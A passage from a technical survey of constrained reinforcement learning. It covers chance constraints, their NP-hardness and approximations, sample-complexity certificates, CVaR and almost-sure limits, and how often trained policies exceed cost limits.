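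Suppose an episode has two steps in a single state. At each step the learner can work, with reward 1 and cost 1, or rest, with reward 0 and cost 0. The threshold is $b = 1$, so only trajectories with two working steps exceed it. One policy works only at the first step and another only at the second, so neither ever exceeds the threshold. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a probability of 1/2 of working at each step. The policy recovered from this average chooses independently at each step, so it works twice and exceeds the threshold in a quarter of its episodes.

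For policies that depend only on the state and the step, the set of permitted occupancy measures is therefore not convex. At $q = 0.05$, the set includes a pair of points whose midpoint lies outside it, so no linear constraint can describe it.

### A knapsack problem in disguise

Xu and Mannor's *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that planning under a chance constraint is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve the knapsack problem, which involves deciding whether some selection of items, each with a value $v_i$ and a weight $w_i$, has a total value of at least $V$ and a total weight of at most $W$.

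In the corresponding decision process, the learner considers the items one by one. Leaving an item earns nothing. Taking it earns $v_i$, but the process moves on to the next item only with probability $2^{-w_i}$. Otherwise it enters a bad state with a penalty larger than all the values together. A selection $I$ avoids the bad state with probability

$$\prod_{i \in I} 2^{-w_i} = 2^{-\sum_{i \in I} w_i}.$$

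Multiplying the probabilities adds the weights. Items of weight 1 and 2, for example, survive with probability $1/2 \times 1/4 = 1/8$, which is $2^{-3}$. A policy thus earns at least $V$ with probability at least $2^{-W}$ exactly when its selection solves the knapsack problem. (Xu and Mannor place the limit on total reward, which has to reach a target, but a limit on cost is the same with the sign reversed.)

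Lu and Yi give a version in which the environment is deterministic. Taking an item costs its weight, and the threshold is the capacity of the knapsack. A deterministic policy then exceeds the threshold either always or never, so the best permitted one takes the best selection that fits. Allowing randomised policies doesn't make the problem easier. With probability $q$, the best randomised policy takes every item, and otherwise it takes the best selection that fits, so the value of that selection could be computed from the policy's expected reward.

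Xu and Mannor also give an algorithm for whole-number rewards. It adds the accumulated reward to the state and solves the resulting CMDP in time polynomial in the horizon, the numbers of states and actions, and the largest reward. This running time is called pseudo-polynomial because the largest reward can grow exponentially with its number of digits. If step costs have twelve decimal places instead of one, a threshold of 5 needs about five trillion levels of accumulated cost instead of 52, although each step cost is only eleven digits longer.

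The difficulty comes from adding up costs. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) compares several ways of combining the costs along a trajectory. Planning takes polynomial time under a single limit on the probability that the largest step cost, or the long-run average cost, passes a threshold. When costs are summed until the trajectory reaches a target, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and therefore NP-hard. For discounted sums it is NP-hard even if the threshold may be off by a small $\varepsilon$. With one constraint, however, the paper's algorithms for both kinds of sum are pseudo-polynomial, so the hard cases need numbers with many digits.

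### What a polynomial-time algorithm relaxes

McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that loses no reward but may exceed the constraint slightly. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, it returns a policy that earns at least as much as the best policy with $\Pr(C > b) \le q$, and that satisfies

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C > b + \varepsilon) \le q + \varepsilon.$$

The theorem relaxes both the cost threshold and the allowed violation probability. With threshold $b = 5$, allowed probability $q = 0.05$ and slack $\varepsilon = 0.01$, up to 6 per cent of trajectories may have a cost above 5.01. The theorem doesn't limit how many have a cost between 5 and 5.01, so a policy whose cost is always 5.005 would pass. Some relaxation is unavoidable unless P = NP, because deciding whether a policy exists that meets the exact constraint is NP-hard.

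The threshold becomes looser because the algorithm rounds the accumulated cost. The allowed level becomes looser because of how the algorithm plans. It gives each state an allowance $x$ for the probability of failing from there on. If no failure occurs at the present step, it chooses an action and divides the allowance among the possible next states so that

$$\sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{s'} \le x.$$

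An allowance of 0.05 can become 0.1 in one of two equally likely next states and 0 in the other. Finding the best way to divide the allowance is a knapsack problem, so the algorithm goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the running total to a grid. It accepts totals slightly above the allowance so that rounding never excludes a good policy.

A designer who can't accept the looser limit can plan with $b - \varepsilon$ and $q - \varepsilon$ instead. The policy then satisfies the original constraint, but the reward guarantee is relative to the best policy under the stricter constraint, which may earn much less than the best policy under the original.

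For randomised policies, relaxing the threshold from $b$ to $b + \varepsilon$ seems to be enough. The planner rounds every cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$ and solves the linear program on the budget-augmented state. Rounding never raises a trajectory's total cost, so every policy that meets the original constraint remains available. It lowers the total by less than $\varepsilon$, so the solution satisfies $\Pr(C > b + \varepsilon) \le q$. This argument is derived here rather than cited, although Xu and Mannor remark that discretisation extends their method to general rewards.

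In the usual example with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this program has 5,002 levels and about 4 million unknowns for $b = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which is large but may still be solvable. The running-time bound for McMahan's algorithm is about $10^{45}$ operations, ignoring constants. The algorithm's main advantage is that it can also find deterministic policies and combine limits of different kinds.

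### One set of samples for every policy

A learner that must estimate the transition probabilities could test a policy by running it many times and counting exceedances. But the result would apply only to that policy, and the example with 52 cost levels has $4^{10{,}400}$ deterministic policies. A learner that tests many policies and keeps the one with the fewest exceedances will also tend to pick one whose count was low by chance.

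Lu and Yi instead bound the exceedance probability of every policy from a single set of samples. They call the bound a Bellman distributional certificate. The learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request. It draws $n$ next states for each pair and records the observed frequencies $\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. It then forms a confidence set $\mathcal C(s,a)$ of all distributions $p$ that satisfy

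$$\text{KL}\bigl(\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, p\bigr) \le \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(\mathcal N - 1)\ln(n+1) + \ln(SA/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly $p$ fits the observed frequencies. As before, $\mathcal N$ is the largest number of possible next states.

For a given policy, the learner fills in a table of failure probabilities, working backwards from the last step. The entry $\bar q_h(s,u)$ is for state $s$ at step $h$ with remaining budget $u$. After the last step, it is 1 if the trajectory has gone over budget and 0 if not. Before that,

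$$\bar q_h(s,u) = \max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal C(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \bar q_{h+1}\bigl(s',\, u - c(s,a)\bigr), \qquad a = \pi_h(s,u),$$

with costs rounded up to the grid, and once a trajectory has gone over budget it counts as a failure for good. Every entry thus assumes the most dangerous transition probabilities that the data still allow.

Suppose an action has led to a safe state in all $n$ samples. The confidence set still includes distributions under which the action fails with probability up to $1 - e^{-\kappa}$, which is 0.26 per cent for 10,000 samples, three possible next states and $\delta = 0.05$. A policy that takes ten such actions in a row gets a certificate of about 2.5 per cent, which is low enough to pass the test for $q = 0.05$. With 1,000 samples the certificate is 19 per cent, so the policy fails the test even though the action never failed in the samples.

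With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $SA = 80$ confidence sets contain the true probabilities. There are only 80 because each state-action pair uses the same set at every step and budget level. If all the sets contain the true probabilities, then by backward induction from the last step, each entry in the table is at least the true failure probability. This holds for all policies at once, so the learner may choose its policy after seeing the data. It chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose certificate is low enough, and reports "unresolved" if there is none.

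### How many samples?

Lu and Yi's theorem is for discounted rewards and costs. With a discount factor $g$, the quantity $1/(1-g)$ plays the role of the horizon. The theorem also needs a safety margin $\rho$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned policy has an exceedance probability of at most $q$. If the solver is exact, its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy whose exceedance probability, after rounding, is at most $q - \rho$. Up to constants and logarithms, this takes

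$$\mathcal N S A \left( \frac{1}{(1-g)^3\,\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-g)\,\rho^2} \right)$$

samples in total. The part with $\varepsilon$ is the price of estimating rewards, and the part with $\rho$ is the price of estimating failure probabilities.

Both parts come from the same bound on the estimated model's error over whole trajectories. Over about $1/(1-g)$ steps, the divergences add up to at most $\kappa/(1-g)$. By Pinsker's inequality, the estimated probability of any event is wrong by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/(2(1-g))}$. Since $\kappa$ shrinks roughly as $\mathcal N/n$, an error below $\rho$ requires $n$ to be of order $\mathcal N/((1-g)\rho^2)$. The reward error is larger by a factor of $1/(1-g)$, because a discounted reward can be that large while a probability is at most 1, so $n$ has to grow by the square of that factor.

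For a fixed $\mathcal N$, a lower bound of the same form shows that no learner can do much better. In the problems that prove the safety part, each state has one hidden action that is slightly safer than the others. A trajectory stays in a state for about $1/(1-g)$ steps, and at each step it fails with a probability of order $1-g$. For the wrong actions to raise the total failure probability by about $\rho$, they must differ from the safe one by about $(1-g)\rho$ per step. Detecting so small a difference takes about

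$$\frac{1-g}{\bigl((1-g)\rho\bigr)^2} = \frac{1}{(1-g)\rho^2}$$

samples for each state and action.

With 20 states, 4 actions, three possible next states, $g = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the reward part of the upper bound is 960,000 samples and the safety part is 24 million. Including the proof's constants and logarithms gives about 120 billion. But the learner computes its certificates from the data, so they may pass much sooner, as in the example with ten safe actions. In Lu and Yi's power-grid experiment, 1,500 samples per state and action were nearly always enough to return some policy.

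Lu and Yi conclude that harder planning doesn't necessarily make learning statistically harder. I find this convincing for the problem they define, but the conclusion depends heavily on that definition.

The learner can sample any state and action directly, so it doesn't have to work out how to reach rarely visited states, and the theorem doesn't count constraint violations during sampling. This setting is realistic for a simulator but not for a hospital ward. The learner also knows all rewards and costs, as well as a bound, independent of $S$, on how many states can follow a given state and action. If any state could follow any other, the upper bound would be of order $S^2A$ instead of $SA$.

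The theorem also assumes a planning oracle, a solver that finds a nearly optimal certified policy within a given class of deterministic policies. In general this is the NP-hard problem from before, so the bound covers the number of samples but not the computing time. Discounting also changes the constraint by giving late accidents little weight. With $g = 0.9$, a cost of 1 at the thirtieth step adds less than 0.05 to the total.

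The margin matters when a good policy lies close to the limit. Suppose the only job that earns anything fails with probability 0.045. A chance constraint with $q = 0.05$ permits it, but with $\rho = 0.01$ the theorem compares the learner only with policies that fail with probability at most 0.04. No deterministic policy that takes the job qualifies, so a learner that earns nothing would satisfy the theorem. Halving $\rho$ raises the threshold to 0.045, which admits the job, but quadruples the number of samples in the safety part.

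### Gradients for a trajectory event

When a policy is a neural network with continuous inputs, a table of states is out of the question. The learner can instead adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ by gradient ascent. Chen and colleagues derive the gradient of the probability that a whole trajectory stays safe:

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \mathbb{1}\{\text{safe}\} \sum_{h} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h) \right].$$

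The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$. Differentiating the product gives the trajectory's probability times the sum in the formula. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient by running the policy, without a model of the environment.

Each term in the sum points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. A safe trajectory reinforces all of its actions, and an unsafe one has no effect. Each action is weighted by whether the entire trajectory was safe, rather than by the reward that follows the action as in the usual policy gradient, because acting safely later can't undo an earlier failure.

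When failures are rare, the estimate is noisy because almost every trajectory reinforces the actions taken in it, and most of these effects cancel. Subtracting 1 from the indicator leaves the average unchanged because the sum has mean zero. Only failed trajectories then count, with a negative sign. If 5 per cent of trajectories fail and the sums are about equally large for failed and successful trajectories, the mean square of the estimate falls by a factor of 19. Lu and Yi use this weighting in their own model-free algorithm.

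Chen and colleagues reduce the noise differently, by replacing what happened after each action with an estimate of the probability of staying safe from then on. A trajectory that fails at the eighth step then still provides information about earlier actions. They prove that the weights in the gradient vary less, but they call the gradient's lower variance an intuition, because the proof leaves out the terms that the weights multiply.

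Their primal-dual algorithm guarantees only that, in the long run, the expected probability of an unsafe trajectory, averaged over all the policies it produces, is at most $q$. As with signed violation, policies that never fail can offset policies that fail too often. The proof assumes that the learner nearly maximises the Lagrangian before each change of the multiplier, but the version in their experiments takes a single gradient step instead.

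### Testing the final policy

Lu and Yi's model-free algorithm adds a test at the end. Its optimisation phase promises only an approximate stationary point, which may be far from the best policy and may not be safe. The learner then runs the candidate on fresh trajectories and counts how many go over the rounded budget. The training data wouldn't do for this, because the learner used them to choose the candidate. Once the candidate is fixed, each new trajectory is an independent trial, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. For one constraint, the test needs

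$$\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\rho^2}$$

trajectories and accepts the policy if the observed share of failures is at most $q - \rho/2$. With $q = 0.05$, $\rho = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 74,000 trajectories and a failure rate of at most 4.5 per cent. The number of trajectories doesn't depend on the number of states or on the size of the network. A policy that truly fails 4 per cent of the time will go over the rounded budget in about 3,000 of them, though, so proving that failures are rare requires causing a good many.

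A much safer policy takes fewer trajectories to certify. If a policy failed 5 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no failure in 59 trajectories would be below 5 per cent. A designer who decides on this test in advance can therefore accept a policy after 59 trajectories without a failure. Each of the two tests covers one policy, so a learner that tries several candidates needs a smaller $\delta$ for each. The tests do not cover the policies that the learner ran during training.

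### Safety during training

Mestres and colleagues bound the violation of every policy along the way. Let $v(\theta)$ be the violation probability minus $q$. Their method updates the parameters in the direction $x$ that is closest to the reward gradient and satisfies

$$\alpha\, v(\theta) + \nabla v(\theta)^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\|x\|^2 \le 0,$$

where the designer chooses the positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. While the policy is safe, $v$ is negative, and its size is the room that remains. The update may raise the violation probability only in proportion to this room. The quadratic term allows for the change in the gradient along the step. With exact values and small enough steps, a learner that starts safe stays safe.

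In practice the learner estimates $v$ and its gradient from $N$ trajectories per update. For a safe starting policy, the theorem then states that $v$ stays below

$$\bar c = u_1 + e + \frac{(\sqrt d\, u_2 + e)^2}{2\alpha(\beta - L\eta)}$$

throughout the first $k$ updates, with probability at least $1 - k\delta'$. Here $e$ is the sampling error, which shrinks as $N$ grows, and $\delta'$ is the permitted probability of error per update. The bias of the estimated violation is at most $u_1$, and the bias of each of the gradient's $d$ entries is at most $u_2$. The largest step size is $\eta$, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of $v$ changes. If the starting policy is unsafe, its excess fades geometrically for a constant step size, down to the same level.

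More trajectories reduce $e$ but not the bias. Suppose a network has 100,000 parameters, each gradient entry has a bias of 0.001, and the denominator is 2. The bias then adds 0.05 to $\bar c$, so a policy with a nominal limit of 5 per cent may fail 10 per cent of the time. The overall confidence also falls with every update, and keeping it at 95 per cent over 1,000 updates requires a $\delta'$ of 0.00005. If gradient entries lie between −1 and 1, a sampling error of 0.01 then requires about 46 billion trajectories per update.

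Lowering the limit by $\bar c$ in planning would restore the exact constraint, but the designer would have to know the bias. Mestres and colleagues have no tight bounds on the bias for the estimators in their robot experiments, and the experiments also don't meet the theorem's conditions on step size and number of trajectories. They describe the guarantee as loose compared with the safety they observed. Counting failures and using the gradient of Chen and colleagues would remove the bias, but failure counts are a sparse signal that tended to stall learning on the robots.

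### Learning online, episode by episode

None of these results bounds regret for a learner that must explore an unknown environment in episodes under a chance constraint. A limited search of the literature up to December 2026 found no such bound, although one may exist. Recent work on online learning, such as *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (October 2026), instead keeps the expected cost of every episode within a limit.

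What does exist is the route through the budget-augmented state, which turns theorems about expected cost into theorems about exceedance. The sharper the original theorem, the better the result. Yu and colleagues prove that a learner with a known safe policy can keep every episode within the expected-cost limit, with regret of order

$$\frac{H^{2.5} S \sqrt{AK}}{\gamma_0},$$

where $\gamma_0$ is again the gap between the safe policy's expected cost and the limit. This is smaller than DOPE's bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$. They get it from tighter estimates of how much the cost of the rest of an episode varies, instead of assuming the worst at every step.

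In the example with 52 cost levels, the theorem must be applied with 1,040 states instead of 20 and a gap of at most 0.05. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the trivial regret of 10 per episode only after about 1.7 trillion episodes. If the learner could share its estimates across cost levels, as in the adaptation of OptCMDP, this would take about 640 million episodes. Justifying that number would require going through the proof again, because Yu and colleagues' estimates of variation depend on the state, which now includes the budget.

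## Can tail-average or worst-case limits serve instead?

A chance constraint limits how many trajectories exceed the threshold $b$, but not how far they exceed it. A limit on the average cost of the worst trajectories restricts both, and a limit that every trajectory must meet allows none to exceed $b$. A designer could use either limit in place of the chance constraint, because each one implies it.

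### The average of the worst trajectories

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $q$ is the mean cost of the worst share $q$ of trajectories. For $q = 0.1$, it is the average over the costliest tenth. If a share $q$ or more of all trajectories cost more than $b$, then the whole of the worst share does, and its average is above $b$. Therefore

$$\text{CVaR}_q(C) \le b \quad \text{implies} \quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(C > b) < q.$$

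Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, prove a lemma for another purpose that also implies that, under the same limit, at most a share $qb/r$ of trajectories can cost $r$ or more, for any $r > b$. With $q = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, at most one trajectory in 100 can cost 10 or more, whereas the chance constraint allows one in ten.

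At $q = 0.1$, the three example policies have CVaRs of 1, 10 and 1.1. Each CVaR equals the policy's largest cost, because that cost occurs in at least a tenth of its trajectories. With $b = 1$, only Policy 1 satisfies the CVaR limit. The chance constraint also rules out Policy 3, but it allows Policy 2, which exceeds the threshold in exactly 10 per cent of trajectories.

The test is especially strict when ordinary trajectories already cost close to $b$. A policy that costs 1 in 99 per cent of trajectories and 1.1 in the rest has a CVaR of 1.01 and fails. But the test is much less strict than an expected-cost limit of $qb$, the substitute that Markov's inequality suggests. A route that always costs 0.9 has a CVaR of 0.9 at every $q$, so a learner may take it in every episode, whereas the expected-cost limit would allow it only once in 18 episodes.

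The exact definition matters when costs take only a few values. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines CVaR as the mean cost given that the cost is at or above its $1-q$ quantile. For continuous costs this is the same number. But Policy 2 costs nothing in 90 per cent of trajectories, so its 90 per cent quantile is 0, and the formula averages over all trajectories and gives 1. Policy 2 would then pass. A formula that works for every distribution is

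$$\text{CVaR}_q(C) = \min_u \left\{ u + \frac1q\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\max\{0,\, C-u\}\bigr] \right\}.$$

For Policy 2, every $u$ between 0 and 10 gives the correct value of 10.

### A budget and a search

The learner can also use the formula to plan, treating $u$ as a budget set at the start of the episode. For a fixed $u$, the expectation is the mean amount by which the cost exceeds $u$. This is an ordinary expected cost when the state includes the remaining budget, so the learner can plan backwards for each $u$ and then search for the best $u$.

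Most regret theory for CVaR is about maximising the average total reward of the worst share $q$ of trajectories. The budget is then a reward target, and the learner minimises the expected shortfall below it. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proved the first regret bound for this objective, of order $\sqrt K$ with a factor of $1/q$. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) improved the dependence on the number of states and steps.

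Before each episode, CVaR-UCBVI estimates the transitions and works backwards to compute an optimistically low estimate of the shortfall for every budget. It starts with the budget that has the best estimated CVaR, then subtracts each reward it receives. Because the reward distributions are known, the algorithm doesn't need to explore each budget level separately.

*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) proves a tighter bound for the same algorithm. The table gives the leading terms for total rewards between 0 and 1, and the number of episodes after which each term falls below the trivial regret of $K$. It uses 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $q = 0.05$, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

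| Result | Leading term | Episodes before it beats $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | $\sqrt{S^3AHK}\,/\,q$ | 128 million |
| Wang and colleagues | $\sqrt{SAK}\,/\,q$ | 32,000 |
| Chen | $\sqrt{SAK/q}$ | 1,600 |

Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the last rate in general. Suppose one action earns nothing with probability $q$ and otherwise earns 1, while another earns nothing with probability $q - \varepsilon$. The first has a CVaR of 0 because the worst fraction $q$ of its outcomes are all failures. For the second, a fraction $\varepsilon/q$ of those worst outcomes are successes, so its CVaR is $\varepsilon/q$. Telling the two apart takes about $q/\varepsilon^2$ trials. With $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, a learner can miss a difference of about $\varepsilon = \sqrt{qA/K}$. Missing it loses $\varepsilon/q$ per episode, or $\sqrt{AK/q}$ in total. A tree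 of actions with rewards only at the last step extends the argument to many states.

Wang and colleagues had matched this rate only for total rewards with a density bounded away from zero. Chen's proof does not need this condition. The regret depends on the variance of the shortfall, which the general proof bounded by 1, but a tighter bound holds. The learner could always choose a budget of 0, which has no shortfall and an objective value of 0. The budget it does choose must therefore have an estimated objective value of at least 0, so its estimated shortfall is at most $q$. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its mean, which is at most $q$ plus the estimation error.

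The smaller terms in the bound, $(SAHK^{1/4} + S^2AH)/q$, still grow as $1/q$. When they are included, the bound falls below $K$ only after about 840,000 episodes instead of 1,600, again ignoring constants. Practical planning also requires a grid of budgets. Wang and colleagues choose a spacing of $1/\sqrt K$ and call the extra regret lower-order, but by their own formula it is $H\sqrt K/q$, which is larger than their leading term in this example. A finer grid fixes this but makes planning slower.

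*Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) handles large state spaces by assuming that $d$ features describe the transitions and letting the learner discover them. The learner finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best CVaR after about $H^7A^2d^4/(q^2\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, so halving $q$ quadruples that number.

### CVaR as a constraint

Small regret in these theorems means a policy's CVaR is close to the best achievable. If the objective is the CVaR of cost, the best achievable value may still be above $b$. If it is below $b$, the learner will keep giving up reward to lower the CVaR more than the limit requires. A designer who wants as much reward as possible subject to $\text{CVaR}_q(C) \le b$ needs CVaR as a constraint. A limited search of the literature up to December 2026 found no regret bound for this problem in episodic decision processes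 with unknown transitions.

Some algorithms can limit the tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), but have no regret bounds. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) presents algorithms that search for locally optimal policies. In an experiment in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), a policy trained without regard to risk had a mean cost of 1.18 and a CVaR of 4.46. With a CVaR constraint, the mean rose to 2.00 and the CVaR fell to 2.00.

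Regret theory exists for the simpler bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among actions and there are no states. *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (2020) counts regret from inferior actions within the risk limit separately from regret from actions over it. If no action meets the limit, it measures how much riskier the chosen actions are than the least risky one. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) also treats this infeasible case separately.

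For episodic problems, a bound follows from the OptCMDP theorem, much as it did for chance constraints, although this is again a derivation that no source makes. A policy meets the CVaR limit exactly when some $u$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\max\{0,\, C-u\}\bigr] \le q\,(b-u).$$

For a fixed $u$, this is an expected-cost limit on the budget-augmented state. Before each episode, the learner can solve the optimistic linear program for every $u$ up to $b$ and play the policy with the highest optimistic reward. The best permitted policy is always available under its own $u$, so the regret proof still works. The errors in mean overspend add up to order $\sqrt K$, and dividing by $q$ converts them into CVaR. With known step costs and estimates shared across budget levels, this gives

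$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl\{0,\; \text{CVaR}_q(\pi_k) - b\bigr\} \;\le\; \tilde O\left(\frac{H^2\sqrt{S\mathcal N A K}}{q}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, apart from a term that does not grow with $K$. In the usual example with three possible next states, $b = 5$ and $q = 0.05$, the leading term beats the trivial bound of $5K$ after about 38 million episodes. The corresponding figure for the chance constraint was 27,000. If costs are multiples of 0.1, the learner also has to solve 51 programs per episode.

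### The worst share of what?

Several papers apply CVaR to something other than a trajectory's total cost. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) apply it to the costs of single steps, pooled over all times and trajectories. They prove strong duality under a Slater-type condition and convergence of their algorithm, but they don't prove a regret bound. In the earlier example, ten steps each cost 1 with probability 0.1. The worst tenth of the steps all cost 1, whether they fall in the same trajectory or in ten different ones, so this kind of limit can't distinguish Policy 2 from Policy 1.

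Iterated CVaR averages over the worst share of next states at every step. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it for tasks such as flying an unmanned helicopter, where the operator must avoid a catastrophe at every stage. If the ten steps are independent, the CVaR of their total at $q = 0.1$ is about 2.8. Iterated CVaR is 10 because it counts only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, even though the probability that all ten steps are costly is one in ten billion.

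Despite this caution, a limit on iterated CVaR does not imply the chance constraint. Suppose that after the first step, 9 per cent of trajectories are certain to have a total cost of 1.01. Each of the others has a total cost of 1.01 with probability 0.09 and otherwise zero. At $q = 0.1$, those others have a CVaR of 0.909 from that point on. The worst tenth at the first step consists of the 9 per cent and another 1 per cent from the others, so its average is 0.9999. The policy therefore meets a limit of 1, but about 17 per cent of its trajectories exceed that limit.

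Du and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt K$ for iterated CVaR, with a factor of up to $1/\sqrt{q^{H-1}}$, or about 32,000 for $q = 0.1$ and ten steps. The factor is smaller if every state a policy can reach is reasonably likely under that policy. In the limit as $q$ approaches zero, the learner maximises the lowest possible total reward. Regret then stops growing with $K$, because the lowest possible total depends only on which transitions can occur, and seeing a transition once proves that it can occur.

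Bongole and colleagues bound the CVaR of an algorithm's total regret, which is the average regret over the worst share of learning runs, with both the data and the environment drawn at random. They obtain the upper bound by choosing a small $\delta$ in an existing theorem, so it grows only with the logarithm of one over the share. Since regret compares mean rewards, such a bound doesn't limit the cost of any single trajectory.

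### Limits that every trajectory must meet

An almost-sure constraint requires $C \le b$ with probability 1. An anytime constraint requires the same of the accumulated cost after every step. The two are equivalent when costs are between 0 and 1, but they can differ when costs can be negative. For example, if a car with a 5-unit tank must use 6 units of fuel before taking on 3, its net consumption of 3 satisfies the almost-sure constraint, but it violates the anytime constraint because it runs out of fuel before it can refuel.

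McMahan and Zhu solve the anytime problem by adding the accumulated cost to the state and forbidding every action that could push it past $b$, however small the probability. This leaves an ordinary decision process without constraints. Some permitted actions still lead to dead ends, such as an accumulated cost of 4.8 when $b = 5$ and every available action costs at least 0.5. Backward planning gives dead ends a value of minus infinity, so the policy avoids actions that could lead to them. The best policy never has to randomise, though it may have to under an expected-cost limit or a chance constraint.

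If the starting state has a value of minus infinity, no policy meets the limit and the algorithm returns "Infeasible". This can easily happen in practice. If a robot's motor can fail at any step with a probability of one in a billion, and the cost of a failure exceeds the budget, no policy meets the limit. Even when a policy does meet it, that policy may earn little reward. In the two-route example with $b = 1$, the learner can never take the fast route and earns nothing, compared with 0.5 under a chance constraint with $q = 0.05$ and 1 under the expected-cost limit.

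Planning under an anytime constraint is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem is a special case. With two such constraints, even finding a permitted policy is NP-hard. As with chance constraints, the difficulty depends on how precisely the costs are specified. If they have $k$ binary digits, the cost accumulated over $H$ steps can take at most $H \cdot 2^{k+1}$ values, which is 20,480 for ten steps and ten digits.

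Here too, rounding costs down makes planning fast without losing reward, but it allows a small overrun. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments with random costs, exact planning for 15 steps took about a minute, while a version that allowed a 10 per cent overrun handled 100 steps in two seconds. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) instead enforces a single limit with no overrun and gives up a little reward. The algorithm finds the lowest worst-case cost for each level of reward, then picks the highest level whose cost fits the budget. Rounding the reward levels keeps this fast and doesn't affect safety.

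Learning a good policy takes about $H^3SAD/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $D$ is the number of possible accumulated costs. In the usual example, with $D = 51$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is 16 million episodes, compared with 320,000 without the limit. Data alone can't prove that an action never exceeds the budget, since 10,000 trials without a violation are still compatible with a violation probability of 0.03 per cent. The learner has to know in advance which costs are possible. If it does, and every state has a zero-cost action, it can keep every trajectory within $b$ from the first episode by taking that action whenever another could exceed the budget. Without such an action, it may unknowingly enter a state from which it can't guarantee staying within $b$, and McMahan and Zhu leave open how to learn without violations in general.

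### Limits on each step

A designer can also limit the cost of each step to some level $\ell$. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) call an action safe if its mean cost is at most $\ell$ and every state it can lead to also has a safe action. Their algorithm, SVAE, needs no known safe policy. It discards an action once the data show that its cost is too high or that it can lead to a state with no remaining candidate actions, and plans optimistically with the rest.

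SVAE's regret grows at most as $\sqrt K$, and only as a power of $\log K$ if the total reward never varies under any safe policy. Its violation is counted like strong violation, but at each step instead of each episode. The violation bound is of order $H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2$, or about 250,000 over a million episodes in the usual example. According to Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, earlier algorithms that start with known safe actions or policies can, with high probability, respect such limits throughout learning.

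If the state and action fully determine the cost of a step, a policy that respects $\ell$ everywhere has $C \le H\ell$ in every trajectory, so setting $\ell = b/H$ guarantees $C \le b$. This is stricter than an anytime constraint. With $b = 5$ and $\ell = 0.5$, it rules out a trajectory with one step of cost 1 and nine of cost 0, even though the total cost is only 1.

If costs are random, the total can exceed $H\ell$, but a limit on mean step costs still restricts it more than a limit on the mean total does. At every step of every trajectory, the expected cost of that step is at most $\ell$, whatever has happened before. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, applied within a single trajectory, therefore gives

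$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C \ge H\ell + t) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{H}\right).$$

For ten steps and $\ell = 0.1$, the mean total is at most 1 and the probability of reaching 5 is at most about 4 per cent. Markov's inequality gives a bound of 20 per cent for the same mean. Policy 2 can't meet this per-step limit if its ten costly steps are consecutive, because after the first costly step, the next has an expected cost of 1.

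## How often do trained policies exceed the limit?

In published experiments, policies trained under a limit on expected cost have exceeded the limit in anywhere from almost none to more than 40 per cent of their episodes. Few papers report this percentage. Many of the reported figures come from neural-network policies whose average cost is also over the limit, so they are weak evidence of how often a policy that meets the limit on average exceeds it in single episodes.

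### Over the limit on average

Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard expected-cost algorithms on simulated robots. In the PointGoal1 task, a robot drives to goals while avoiding hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, each violation adds 1 to the cost, and the expected cost should be at most 25. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and reported the mean cost over all 100 and over the ten with the highest cost.

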